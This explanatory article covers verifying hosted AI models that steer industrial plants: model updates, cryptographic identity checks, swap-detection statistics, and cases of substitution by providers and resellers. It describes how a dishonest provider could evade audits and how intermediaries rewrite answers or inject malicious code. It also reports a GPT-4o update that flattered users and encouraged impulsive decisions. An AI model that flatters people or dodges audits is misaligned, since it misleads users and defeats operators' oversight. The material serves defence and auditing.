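# Updating an AI model at the provider without changing the system it serves, and checking that the model has not been swapped

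## A remote model, a deployed plant and the interface between them

Some industrial and building control systems send sensor readings over a network to an AI model on another company's computers. The model returns a command or a recommendation, and software on site acts on it. Control engineers use "plant" to mean the equipment under control, its sensors, its actuators (the valves, fans and motors that carry out commands) and the software on site. The operator runs the plant and bears the consequences of acting on the model's outputs. The provider hosts the model and answers the plant's requests.

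The interface between the two is a fixed agreement on what the plant sends, what it receives, how fast, and what evidence must come with each answer. While the interface stays the same, the provider can improve or withdraw a model without anyone visiting the plant. This arrangement can also hide changes the operator never agreed to, because a setpoint of 18 degrees looks the same whichever model produced it.

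A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on the provider's settings, such as numerical precision or standing instructions in the prompt. A model version is one exact set of weights with its settings. Substitution is when a provider answers with a version other than the one it claims to use. Tampering is when someone alters the claimed version's weights, prompt, code or outputs without authorisation.

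### One cycle of the loop

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a loop of this kind at several Google data centres. Every five minutes, a cloud service took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the service chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints. It sent the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before the equipment carried them out. Staff could exit AI control at any time and return to the ordinary on-site rules.

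Later systems are arranged in much the same way. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports on two large buildings where engineers modified the management system so that it could switch between its usual controller and an external agent. The interface sent out only about 50 measurements every five minutes and received 12 values back, which were a mix of setpoints and commands to turn equipment on or off. The building's own safety checks could alter a command before passing it on. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a gateway at the data-centre company Equinix that translates recommendations for the local systems and withholds any that would take the site outside safe operating limits.

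Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including uncertainty estimates, automatic failover and human override. None identifies which model version issued a command. Google had little need for this because it both provided the model and operated the plant. The need is greater when the provider and operator are different organisations.

### A plant small enough to calculate

Control theorists often write a plant as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where x is the state of the plant, u is the command and t counts time steps. Schlor and Allgöwer (2026), in *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control*, use this form. A very small case of it will serve as a running example. Let x be the deviation of a room from its target temperature, in degrees, and let

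x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

The remote model receives x(t) and returns u(t) = −kx(t). Its only weight is the positive number k, so a new version of the model is a new value of k.

With no command, u is zero and the deviation grows by a fifth at every step, so x(t) = 1.2ᵗx(0). A room that starts one degree too warm is about 2.5 degrees too warm after five steps, 6.2 after ten and 38 after twenty. No real room would follow the formula that far, but the early steps are realistic enough, and ten steps take only fifty minutes with Google's five-minute cycle. A room exactly on target would stay there only until the first disturbance, however small.

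When any check flags an answer as suspicious, the plant needs a replacement, usually from a simple fallback controller on site. It cannot discard the answer and wait, because waiting is itself a command of zero. A check that must clear each command before the plant acts on it has to finish within the time step.

### Who can see and change what

| Party | What it sees | What it can change | What others rely on it for |
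|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The plant's readings, the weights and all settings | The model version and every answer | Running the claimed version, correctly |
| Cloud host, which rents computers to the provider | Whatever its machines process, unless encryption or special hardware hides it | Files and programs on those machines | Leaving the provider's software alone |
| Reseller, which passes requests on to providers | Requests and answers in transit | Which model answers, and the content in both directions | Forwarding requests to the model the customer named |
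| Operator | Readings, commands and the evidence that comes with them; usually not the weights | The plant, its on-site checks and the contract | Keeping the checks and the fallback in working order |
| Regulator | Records from the operator and the provider | The rules and the permission to operate | Judging whether the records suffice |
| Attacker | Depends on the position: network, host, provider or plant | Depends on the position | Nothing |

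One company may appear in several rows. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers computer systems that monitor or control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other US agencies and agencies from six more countries. The document advises operators to agree explicitly on each party's duties with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. It also advises them to find out where a vendor hosts its models and how it uses plant data, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off themselves.

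*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes resellers' gateways that put models from competing vendors behind a single address, so the model that answers may not be the one the customer requested. A gateway may send all requests or only some of them to a different model, and both count as substitution in the broad sense. The cause may be misconfiguration or cost control rather than misrepresentation, so proof of a swap does not by itself prove fraud.

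Attackers differ mainly in where they operate. Stabile, Lucia and colleagues (2024), in *A Verifiable Computing Scheme for Encrypted Control Systems*, note that early research on the security of such systems centred on attackers in the network who alter readings or commands in transit. An authenticated connection stops such attacks, but it doesn't stop someone inside the cloud from replacing the control logic, because the false commands then arrive over the authenticated connection. The cloud provider may also be the attacker. Schlor and Allgöwer consider the possibility that a provider skips the requested computation to save money or commit fraud.

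### Four questions about one answer

Suppose the operator has agreed to k = 0.7, the room is two degrees too warm, and the command u = −1.4 arrives. The operator can ask which model version ran, whether it ran correctly on this reading, whether the command is safe to act on, and who approved that version for this plant. Answering one of these questions may leave the others open.

The two most closely related questions are which version of the model ran and whether it ran correctly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) observe that customers of cloud models have no guarantee on either point. They distinguish two strengths of protection. The weaker one catches a server that used a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one. The stronger one must also catch arbitrary cheating, such as running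 the right model and then editing its output. They also mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. Knowing which version ran during an audit therefore gives little assurance about which version users get afterwards.

The plant could in principle answer both questions by repeating the calculation, which for the room is one multiplication. Repeating a large model's calculation would defeat the purpose of hosting the model elsewhere. In *Authenticated Computation of Control Signal from Dynamic Controllers*, Cheon, Kim and colleagues therefore require that checking a command take the plant less computation than calculating it.

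Safety has to be checked separately from identity, because either check can pass when the other would fail. The right version can run without error and still produce a bad command, for example after a change in the production process has made its training data out of date. Stabile and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces the control logic but keeps the plant inside the legitimate controller's working range so that the safety mechanisms on site do not detect the change. Such an attacker might waste energy or wear out a compressor for months.

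People and institutions grant approval, and no calculation on the command can establish that they have. A version may be the one the provider claims, and harmless so far, even if nobody with the authority to test it for this plant has done so. Both the operator and regulators need a record that a responsible party has endorsed. CISA warns that the difficulty of tracing AI decisions can complicate regulatory audits.

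### Hashes, commitments, signatures and nonces

Most evidence about a remote model rests on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and with a good hash function it is impractical to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify weights that fill hundreds of gigabytes.

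A commitment is a short value that fixes a model version without revealing it. For a large model, a hash of the weights and settings is usually enough. For the room's model, a hash alone would hide nothing, because an outsider could hash 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on until one matched. So the provider would add a long random string before hashing and keep that string secret until it opened the commitment.

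A commitment to the weights alone is not enough, because the same weights can give different answers under different settings. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a certificate for each answer. The certificate holds hashes of the query, the response and the list of weight files, and records the software version and the level of quantisation (storing or computing with fewer bits per number, which takes fewer computing resources and slightly changes the outputs).

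A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that the signer hands out. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to exactly that message. A valid signature shows that the key's holder vouched for the message, but the holder may have vouched for a false message or a bad model.

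The plant sends a nonce, a random number used only once, with its request and accepts only a signed answer that incorporates it. A recording of an earlier valid answer therefore fails. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes this exchange for small devices. The request carries a challenge, and the device returns its output with evidence that it may produce only after the challenge arrives. The precaution matters in control because, as Schlor and Allgöwer point out, the plant runs without feedback while old commands are replayed and can become unstable.

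### Pinning a model or pinning a signer

To check any of this evidence, the plant must start from a value it already holds and trusts. Storing that value on site is called pinning, and how freely the provider can update the model depends largely on what the plant pins.

If an operator pins the hash of one model version, the plant will accept evidence only for that version. However, every update changes the hash, so someone has to install a new value at every plant before the plant can use the new version. Luo and colleagues retrained their model daily on all the data collected so far, so a pinned hash would have lasted one day. The operator could let each plant download the latest hash automatically, but the operator would then have to trust whoever publishes the hashes, and the check would lose most of its strictness.

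The alternative is to pin a signer's public key. The plant then accepts any version signed with the matching private key, so an update requires no change on site. It will also accept a version that the signer approved by mistake or under pressure, or one signed with a stolen key. Operators can reduce these risks with rules about which signed versions to accept. They can also give the private key to an independent tester or keep it themselves, but they must still trust whoever holds it. A limit on the model's commands avoids the dilemma because it holds through every update, but it does not identify which model is sending them.

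### False alarms, power and the evidence from text

Some checks look for statistical signs of a swap in the model's outputs instead of using keys or hashes. Two probabilities describe how accurate such a check is. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider. Power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one, and is meaningful only for a stated kind of cheating and number of requests. A low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a check works, because a check that never flags any provider has a false-alarm rate of zero and no power.

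Most measurements of model updates and swap checks come from text-only uses of hosted models. A firm that uses a hosted language model to draft letters faces the same four questions as the operator of a cooling plant, except that the model produces text instead of commands. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from TokenRhythm Technologies, checks for responses that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services running the claimed model. With 200 requests, and a cheaper or older model answering one in ten, its probability of detecting the substitution ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across the four main settings. It was zero in one further setting, which used long answers from an earlier release of the same model.

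Honest providers cause false alarms because they adjust how a model runs, often without documenting it. *AgentProv* (2026) found that when a provider adds instructions to the prompt, text-based tests can wrongly indicate that it is serving a different model.

These figures need care when the answers control equipment. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate, run at every five-minute step, would reject about 14 commands a day from the correct model, and the fallback would have to take over each time. A test that needs 200 answers would take almost 17 hours at one request every five minutes, unless the operator sent extra test requests alongside the real ones.

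## Updating the model at the provider: what it saves and what it can upset

Suppose the provider of the room's model finds that k = 1.0 works better than k = 0.7. It tests the new version, loads it onto its servers beside the old one and sends it a small share of requests while engineers watch for trouble. If all goes well, the provider moves the remaining requests over and keeps the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. The plant still sends x = 2 to the same address, but it now receives u = −2.0 instead of −1.4, and the room ends the step 0.4 degrees too warm instead of 1.0.

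### What a central update saves

Updating the model at the provider doesn't require anyone to visit the site, stop the equipment or install anything, and the provider does the same work for one plant as for a thousand. Updates to text services can take effect quickly. OpenAI announced in early October 2026 that it had made two of its models about 50% faster for subscribers in all its products, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5* (2026). Users had to do nothing and could expect to notice the difference within two hours.

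The plant also needs little computing power. In Luo and colleagues' study, the buildings exchanged a few dozen values with the external agent at each step, which any office computer could handle. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes and needs specialised processors. Running it on site at a thousand plants would mean installing those processors at each plant and sending 200 terabytes in total at every update. The saving is smaller for small models, and the room's model could easily run on site.

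Providers can also repair faults centrally. If a new version is faulty, engineers send requests back to the old one, and every plant gets its former controller back at the next step.

### Comparison with software pushed to devices

The usual alternative is to send new software to every device. This went wrong in July 2024, when an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) dates the release to 18 July. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, report Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That was enough to ground flights, force broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking (TRT World, *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices*, 2024).

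CrowdStrike had distributed the update over the network, but many of the machines then had to be repaired in person because they crashed before they could fetch a correction. For machines that kept crashing, the instructions in CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) were to start Windows in safe mode or its recovery environment, delete one faulty file and restart. Staff might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. The instructions on Microsoft's support page *KB5042421* begin with holding down the power button for ten seconds. Microsoft later released a USB tool that automated some of the work, but somebody still had to plug it in. At an assumed ten minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take 1.4 million hours.

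A faulty hosted model doesn't stop the plant's own computer from starting, so recovery is much easier. However, a bad version can spread just as quickly as a bad software update, and restoring the old model won't repair a pipe that froze while the new one was running.

### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

Whether a customer receives updates automatically depends largely on the model name in its requests. Major language model providers have offered both aliases, which are names they can point at a newer version at any time, and dated snapshots, which are names they promise to keep pointing at the same model. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's alias gpt-4o pointed first to gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and later to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Customers who used the alias changed models without editing anything, while those who had requested the May snapshot kept it.

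Providers eventually retire snapshots to free computers for new models. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it would fail. A snapshot therefore lets an operator postpone an update and choose the week it happens, but not refuse it indefinitely. Sixty days may be short for a plant that tests changes only during scheduled maintenance.

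Model names in consumer products are less precise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under one name. 新智元's *GPT-5.6正式发布，史上最强但被自己坑惨了* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that, in the names of its 2026 models, the number marks the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting tiers that the company can update separately. Two versions can therefore share a full name. On 6 August 2026, ChatGPT users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on the earlier one. OpenAI's safety report on that release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them as "July" and "August". A contract that specified "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have allowed either version.

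Even a dated snapshot does not fix everything that makes up a model version in the sense used here. It usually fixes the weights, but the provider may still change the hardware, the numerical precision or the software that runs the model. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), providers often make such changes without notice. Some are dishonest, but many are routine engineering.

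### Better on average, worse in particular cases

Suppose an operator has 1,000 test cases, and an update raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. The number of correct answers rises from 900 to 920. This could mean that the new version fixed 20 answers and left the rest alone, but it could also mean that it fixed 50 and broke 30:

| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
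| Old version correct | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 newly broken answers can do harm out of proportion to their number. Staff may have learned to work around the old model's errors, but 30 of the new version's 80 errors are in places where they had come to trust it. The errors may also cluster. If the cases came evenly from ten plants, each with 90 of its 100 answers correct, and all 30 broken answers fell at a plant that got none of the fixes, accuracy there would drop from 90% to 60% even though the provider would see an improvement overall.

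OpenAI's August release had similarly mixed results. On three sets of difficult factual prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of its messages that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke it tripled. OpenAI had designed these conversations to be difficult and found no increase in bad responses in trials with real users. It released the model and said it would look into the difference. Operators have reason to compare the old and new versions case by case on their own data, because a loss that matters at one site may not show up in the provider's average.

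In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the study helped establish that a hosted model can get worse at a task while keeping its name.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all ChatGPT users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had about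 500 million weekly users at the time and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a single default personality.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and a small trial group liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the update.

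A plant operator in the same position would have had little warning. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance and gave little detail in its release notes. It could reverse the change centrally, without any action by users, but about five days still passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. A plant that received a command every five minutes would act on more than 1,400 commands in that time.

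### Faults in the software around the model

The provider can also upset a plant without meaning to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the company's serving systems in August and September 2025. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 to its programming tool Claude Code and related products.

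| What changed | Dates | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | An error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Corrected routing, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
| Text from Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A misconfigured server sometimes favoured words that made no sense in context | Rollback and new tests for unexpected characters |
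| Word selection in Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | New code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processors | Rollback and a more exact method |
| Claude Code's default level of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Anthropic lowered it to shorten waiting times | Return to the higher level |
| Claude Code's record of its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug deleted the record repeatedly instead of once | Corrected code |
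| Claude Code's standing instructions | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A limit on the length of answers made its programming worse | Removal of the limit |

The 2025 routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some customers were affected far more than others because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

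The compiler bug had a longer history. To choose the next word or part of a word, the software ranks the candidates by probability. Some steps of that calculation used 16 bits per number and others used 32, so they could produce different top candidates, and the most probable one sometimes disappeared. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed it after rewriting the code, because they believed the rewrite had solved the underlying problem. The removal exposed another fault that the workaround had been hiding, in a fast approximate method for finding the top candidates. As a result, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

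Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to tell from the usual complaints at first, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. The company's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers learned the scale of the problem only afterwards. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's first notice about Sonnet 4, which referred to "a small percentage" of requests.

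The compiler bug altered answers without altering any weights, so a plant that compared a hash of the weights with the agreed one would have found a match. The 2026 faults were even further from the model. They worsened results for people using Claude Code but didn't affect customers who sent requests to the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one test. Chauvin and colleagues report that bad updates or rogue employees changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok three times in 2025. An operator's record therefore has to cover the weights, the settings and any software between the model and the plant.

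A provider that reports a fault promptly may have little to say about it at first. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) told customers of its programming interface that the company was investigating a potential issue and checking how it affected users. An operator reading that notice would have had to decide whether to switch to the fallback controller before anyone knew the cause.

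### An update that makes a stable loop unstable

In a control loop, each answer affects the next question. A slightly worse letter from a language model is just a slightly worse letter, but a command that is slightly too strong changes the room, and the changed room becomes the model's next input. In the running example, putting the model's command u(t) = −kx(t) into the equation for the room gives

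x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t).

Every step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k. The deviation shrinks toward zero only if that factor is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 1.0 the factor is 0.2, so a room that starts one degree too warm is 0.2 degrees too warm after one step and 0.04 after two.

Suppose an update changes k to 2.3. The factor becomes −1.1, so the model overcorrects by a little more each time. The room goes from 1 degree too warm to 1.1 too cold, then 1.21 too warm, then 1.33 too cold. After 25 steps, or just over two hours on a five-minute cycle, it is more than ten degrees off.

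This fault is easy to miss in testing. The first command, −2.3 for a room one degree too warm, is strong but not absurd. A tester who scores commands one at a time against recorded readings never sees the overshoot, because those readings don't change in response to the commands. The size of the change to k doesn't reliably predict the fault either. Raising k from 1.0 to 2.1 still lets the room temperature settle, though slowly, while a further increase to 2.3 makes it diverge.

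A gradual release can hide the problem too. If the provider sends a random tenth of each plant's requests to the new version, the loop multiplies the deviation by 0.2 at about nine steps in ten and by −1.1 at the others, so the room settles quickly and the trial looks like a success. The deviation would still shrink in the long run as long as the new version answered less than about 94% of requests. To discover the fault early, the provider would have to move a few plants entirely to the new version and leave the others on the old one. Those few plants would need protection during the trial.

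Speed matters as well. Suppose a new version keeps k at 1.0 but takes longer to answer, so that each command is based on the reading from one step earlier. The equation becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − kx(t−1),

and the room now settles only if k lies between 0.2 and 1.0. The old value of 1.0, which used to be comfortable, is right on the limit, and the room swings back and forth without settling. A provider could cause this by installing a larger and more accurate model. The interface therefore has to limit how old a reading may be when the plant acts on the answer.

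### When the model is withdrawn

A plant that depends on a hosted model can also lose access to it, sometimes with no notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Staff at the media company Every, an early customer, had used GPT-5.6 Sol for about a month to manage email, track decisions and run marketing campaigns, but lost access at the end of June while the model went through government review (Parrott, *Vibe Check*, 2026).

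This is a nuisance for an office, but a plant has to be controlled in the meantime. The Anthropic withdrawal lasted 19 days, or almost 5,500 five-minute steps. A fallback controller designed to keep equipment safe for an hour while engineers restore a connection may be too crude or too wasteful to run that equipment for nearly three weeks. Operators therefore need to test the fallback over long periods, including in the weather or production conditions where the remote model is most useful. A dated snapshot gives no protection here, because the provider can't serve a model the government has ordered it to withdraw.

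When the provider withdraws a model version, it may be able to offer an older one the same day. A plant that has pinned a signer's key can switch to the older version as soon as the signer approves it, but a plant that has pinned the withdrawn version's hash must stay on its fallback until someone installs a new hash.

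## How a served model gets replaced or altered

Anyone who controls part of the route between the model and the plant may be able to replace or alter the model, or change its answers. The table lists the main ways this happens.

| Route | Who takes it, and why | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model for every request | Provider or reseller, to cut costs | Perhaps worse control from a certain date on |
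| A cheaper model for a fraction of requests | The same parties, to cut costs with less risk of discovery or to cope with heavy demand | An occasional odd command |
| Undisclosed quantisation | Provider, to use fewer processors | Usually nothing |
| A different source behind a reseller | Reseller, to buy cheaply or to serve customers whom the official provider excludes | The expected model name on every answer |
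| Rewritten answers | Intermediary, for theft or sabotage | A plausible command that the model never produced |
| An altered system prompt or sampling rule | Employee or intruder, deliberately; engineer, by mistake | Changed behaviour, although the hash of the weights still matches |
| Altered weights | Employee or intruder with access to the stored files | Anything from slight waste to an unstable plant |
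| Return to an old, flawed version | Intruder who wants to exploit the flaw; staff who restore the wrong backup | A fault that the provider had already repaired |

### A cheaper model for some of the requests

Suppose the agreed model costs the provider one cent per answer and a cheaper one costs a fifth of a cent. If the provider sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model, its average cost falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 cents, a saving of 8%. In general, diverting a fraction f of requests to a model with c times the cost saves a fraction f(1 − c) of the provider's cost. At a price of 1.25 cents per answer, the 8% saving raises the provider's profit from 0.25 to 0.33 cents, or by almost a third.

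A plant that sends one request every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, which cost the provider about $1,051 to answer. Diverting a tenth of them saves $84, and few providers would risk a contract for that. But a provider that applies the same routing rule to all its customers saves 8% of its whole computing bill, and that rule affects the plant too.

In the room from the running example, suppose the agreed model has k = 1.0 and the cheaper one has k = 0.5. When the room is two degrees too warm and the cheaper model answers, the command is −1.0 instead of −2.0, and the room ends the step 1.4 degrees too warm instead of 0.4. The agreed model will probably answer the next request and correct most of the error. About 29 commands a day would come from the wrong model, and the operator would see a slightly less steady temperature, which could just as well be due to the weather. With a model this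 simple, the operator could calculate k from the command and the deviation, but there is no such shortcut for a large model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could make the swap harder to detect. It could mix in the cheaper model at random, and reduce its share whenever the pattern of requests looked like an audit. It could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The paper adds that some providers may switch models because the requested one is overloaded. An operator can't confirm which model is running by asking it. In the paper's experiments, models could often name their family or developer, but they answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a line in the system prompt could usually make a model give a false name.

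### Fewer bits per number

A provider can also keep the model but store its weights less precisely. Using eight bits per weight instead of 16 halves the space the model takes up, so it needs fewer processors. In the room's model, the provider could store k = 0.7 as a four-bit number, which has 16 possible values. If these run from 0 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25, the provider has to round k to 0.75, and the command for a room two degrees too warm becomes −1.5 instead of −1.4.

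Quantisation is common and often harmless, and a provider that announces it deceives nobody. Unannounced quantisation counts as substitution and is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their eight-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had reported about 98% accuracy with the same method when the texts came from different models.

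Small rounding errors matter more when the output is long or when a decision depends on it. The Chinese AI company Moonshot AI checks how others serve its models using a mathematics test with long answers, because short tests don't reveal the damage from quantisation, according to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. At a plant, a small change in a setpoint will seldom matter, but if a score determines whether a pump runs, a small change can start the pump when it should have stayed off.

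### Resellers and "shadow" services

Many customers reach a model through an intermediary instead of directly through the provider. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the reasons software developers do this, including lower cost, simpler handling of access keys and a spare model if the usual one fails. The intermediary forwards each request using the key of an account it has picked, and the customer usually can't see which account or model it used.

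*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a less open kind of reseller, which it calls a shadow API. These services sell access to well-known models on their own keys, bypass the official provider's regional restrictions and don't document where their answers come from. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written.

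Researchers tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting method, which sends a model a set of chosen questions and measures how closely its answers resemble those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. One service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights.

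Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, and such a swap would be unlikely to save money. The models that two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, which has about nine billion weights, yet they scored only about two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to come so close, so the fingerprint may have identified the wrong substitute. When the researchers tested the method on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps, but that trial covered only six set-ups.

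A service can also pass the fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official model. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while all three services scored about 37% under the same name, despite having passed the fingerprint check for that model. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model but cut short its reasoning to save money. An operator who checked only the weights would have missed the drop in accuracy.

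Newer models have the same problem. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Nine resellers differed measurably from the official service on at least one model. At the worst of them, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% when accessed directly from Anthropic. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine still differed, and so did two resellers that had not differed before, so a reseller that passes one check may fail a later one.

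Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) than the official service did for identical requests. The official service counted one question as 36 tokens, while three of the resellers counted it as more than 4,400. A reseller may have added hidden instructions to the request or inflated the count, and the customer can't tell which. At the one such reseller whose account balance could be checked, customers paid for the extra tokens.

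Paying more is only weak protection against a replaced or altered model. Wu and colleagues found differences at seven of ten cheap resellers and at two of ten resellers that charged the official price or more, but a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' smaller sample, price did not predict how much accuracy a service lost.

### Intermediaries that rewrite answers

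An intermediary can do harm without changing the model. The plant's connection to the reseller and the reseller's connection to the provider are both encrypted, but the reseller decrypts everything that passes between them. It could change the model's correct command of −1.4 to +1.4, and a room that was two degrees too warm would end the step 3.8 degrees too warm instead of 1.0.

Programs that let a language model operate a computer face the same danger. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a program executes a command even if someone has altered it on its way back to the program. On a developer's machine, that command runs with the developer's own authority.

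Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for intermediaries that abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid services and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen accessed decoy login details the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet. Two used techniques to avoid detection, so others may have gone unnoticed. The researchers also note that no provider used cryptography to protect an answer all the way from the model to the customer.

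Wu and colleagues checked 3,332 answers from their resellers for malicious additions and confirmed none. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because the resellers were businesses with public prices and card payments, while most of Liu and colleagues' services were free. Wu and colleagues' requests were also simple, with no passwords to steal or commands to execute, so an intermediary that waits for a valuable target would have had no reason to act. A plant is a valuable target, so a clean result on harmless test requests gives its operator little assurance.

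### The right weights with the wrong settings

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any company can serve them. After complaints that its Kimi K2 model behaved differently from one vendor to another, Moonshot began sending each vendor the same 4,000 requests and comparing the results with those from its own service. The test covers tool calls, in which a model outputs instructions for other software in a fixed format. Tool calls are a text service's closest equivalent to commands sent to a plant.

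Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025 on two measures. The first is how often a vendor's model agrees with the official one on when to make a tool call. Moonshot's own service scored at least 82.71% when compared with itself, so the company accepts anything above 80%. Most vendors passed for the September 2025 version of K2, but Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. The second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. Moonshot and several vendors reached 100%, while four vendors scored about 72%.

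The four vendors may have run the right weights on software similar to SGLang or vLLM, even though their results look like evidence of cheaper models. Moonshot also tested these two free programs, which many companies use to serve models, and they scored 73% and 76% on format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's search for the fault and recommends copies of K2 with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into a model's input format. Moonshot traced many other poor results to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and its own service now rejects the wrong values.

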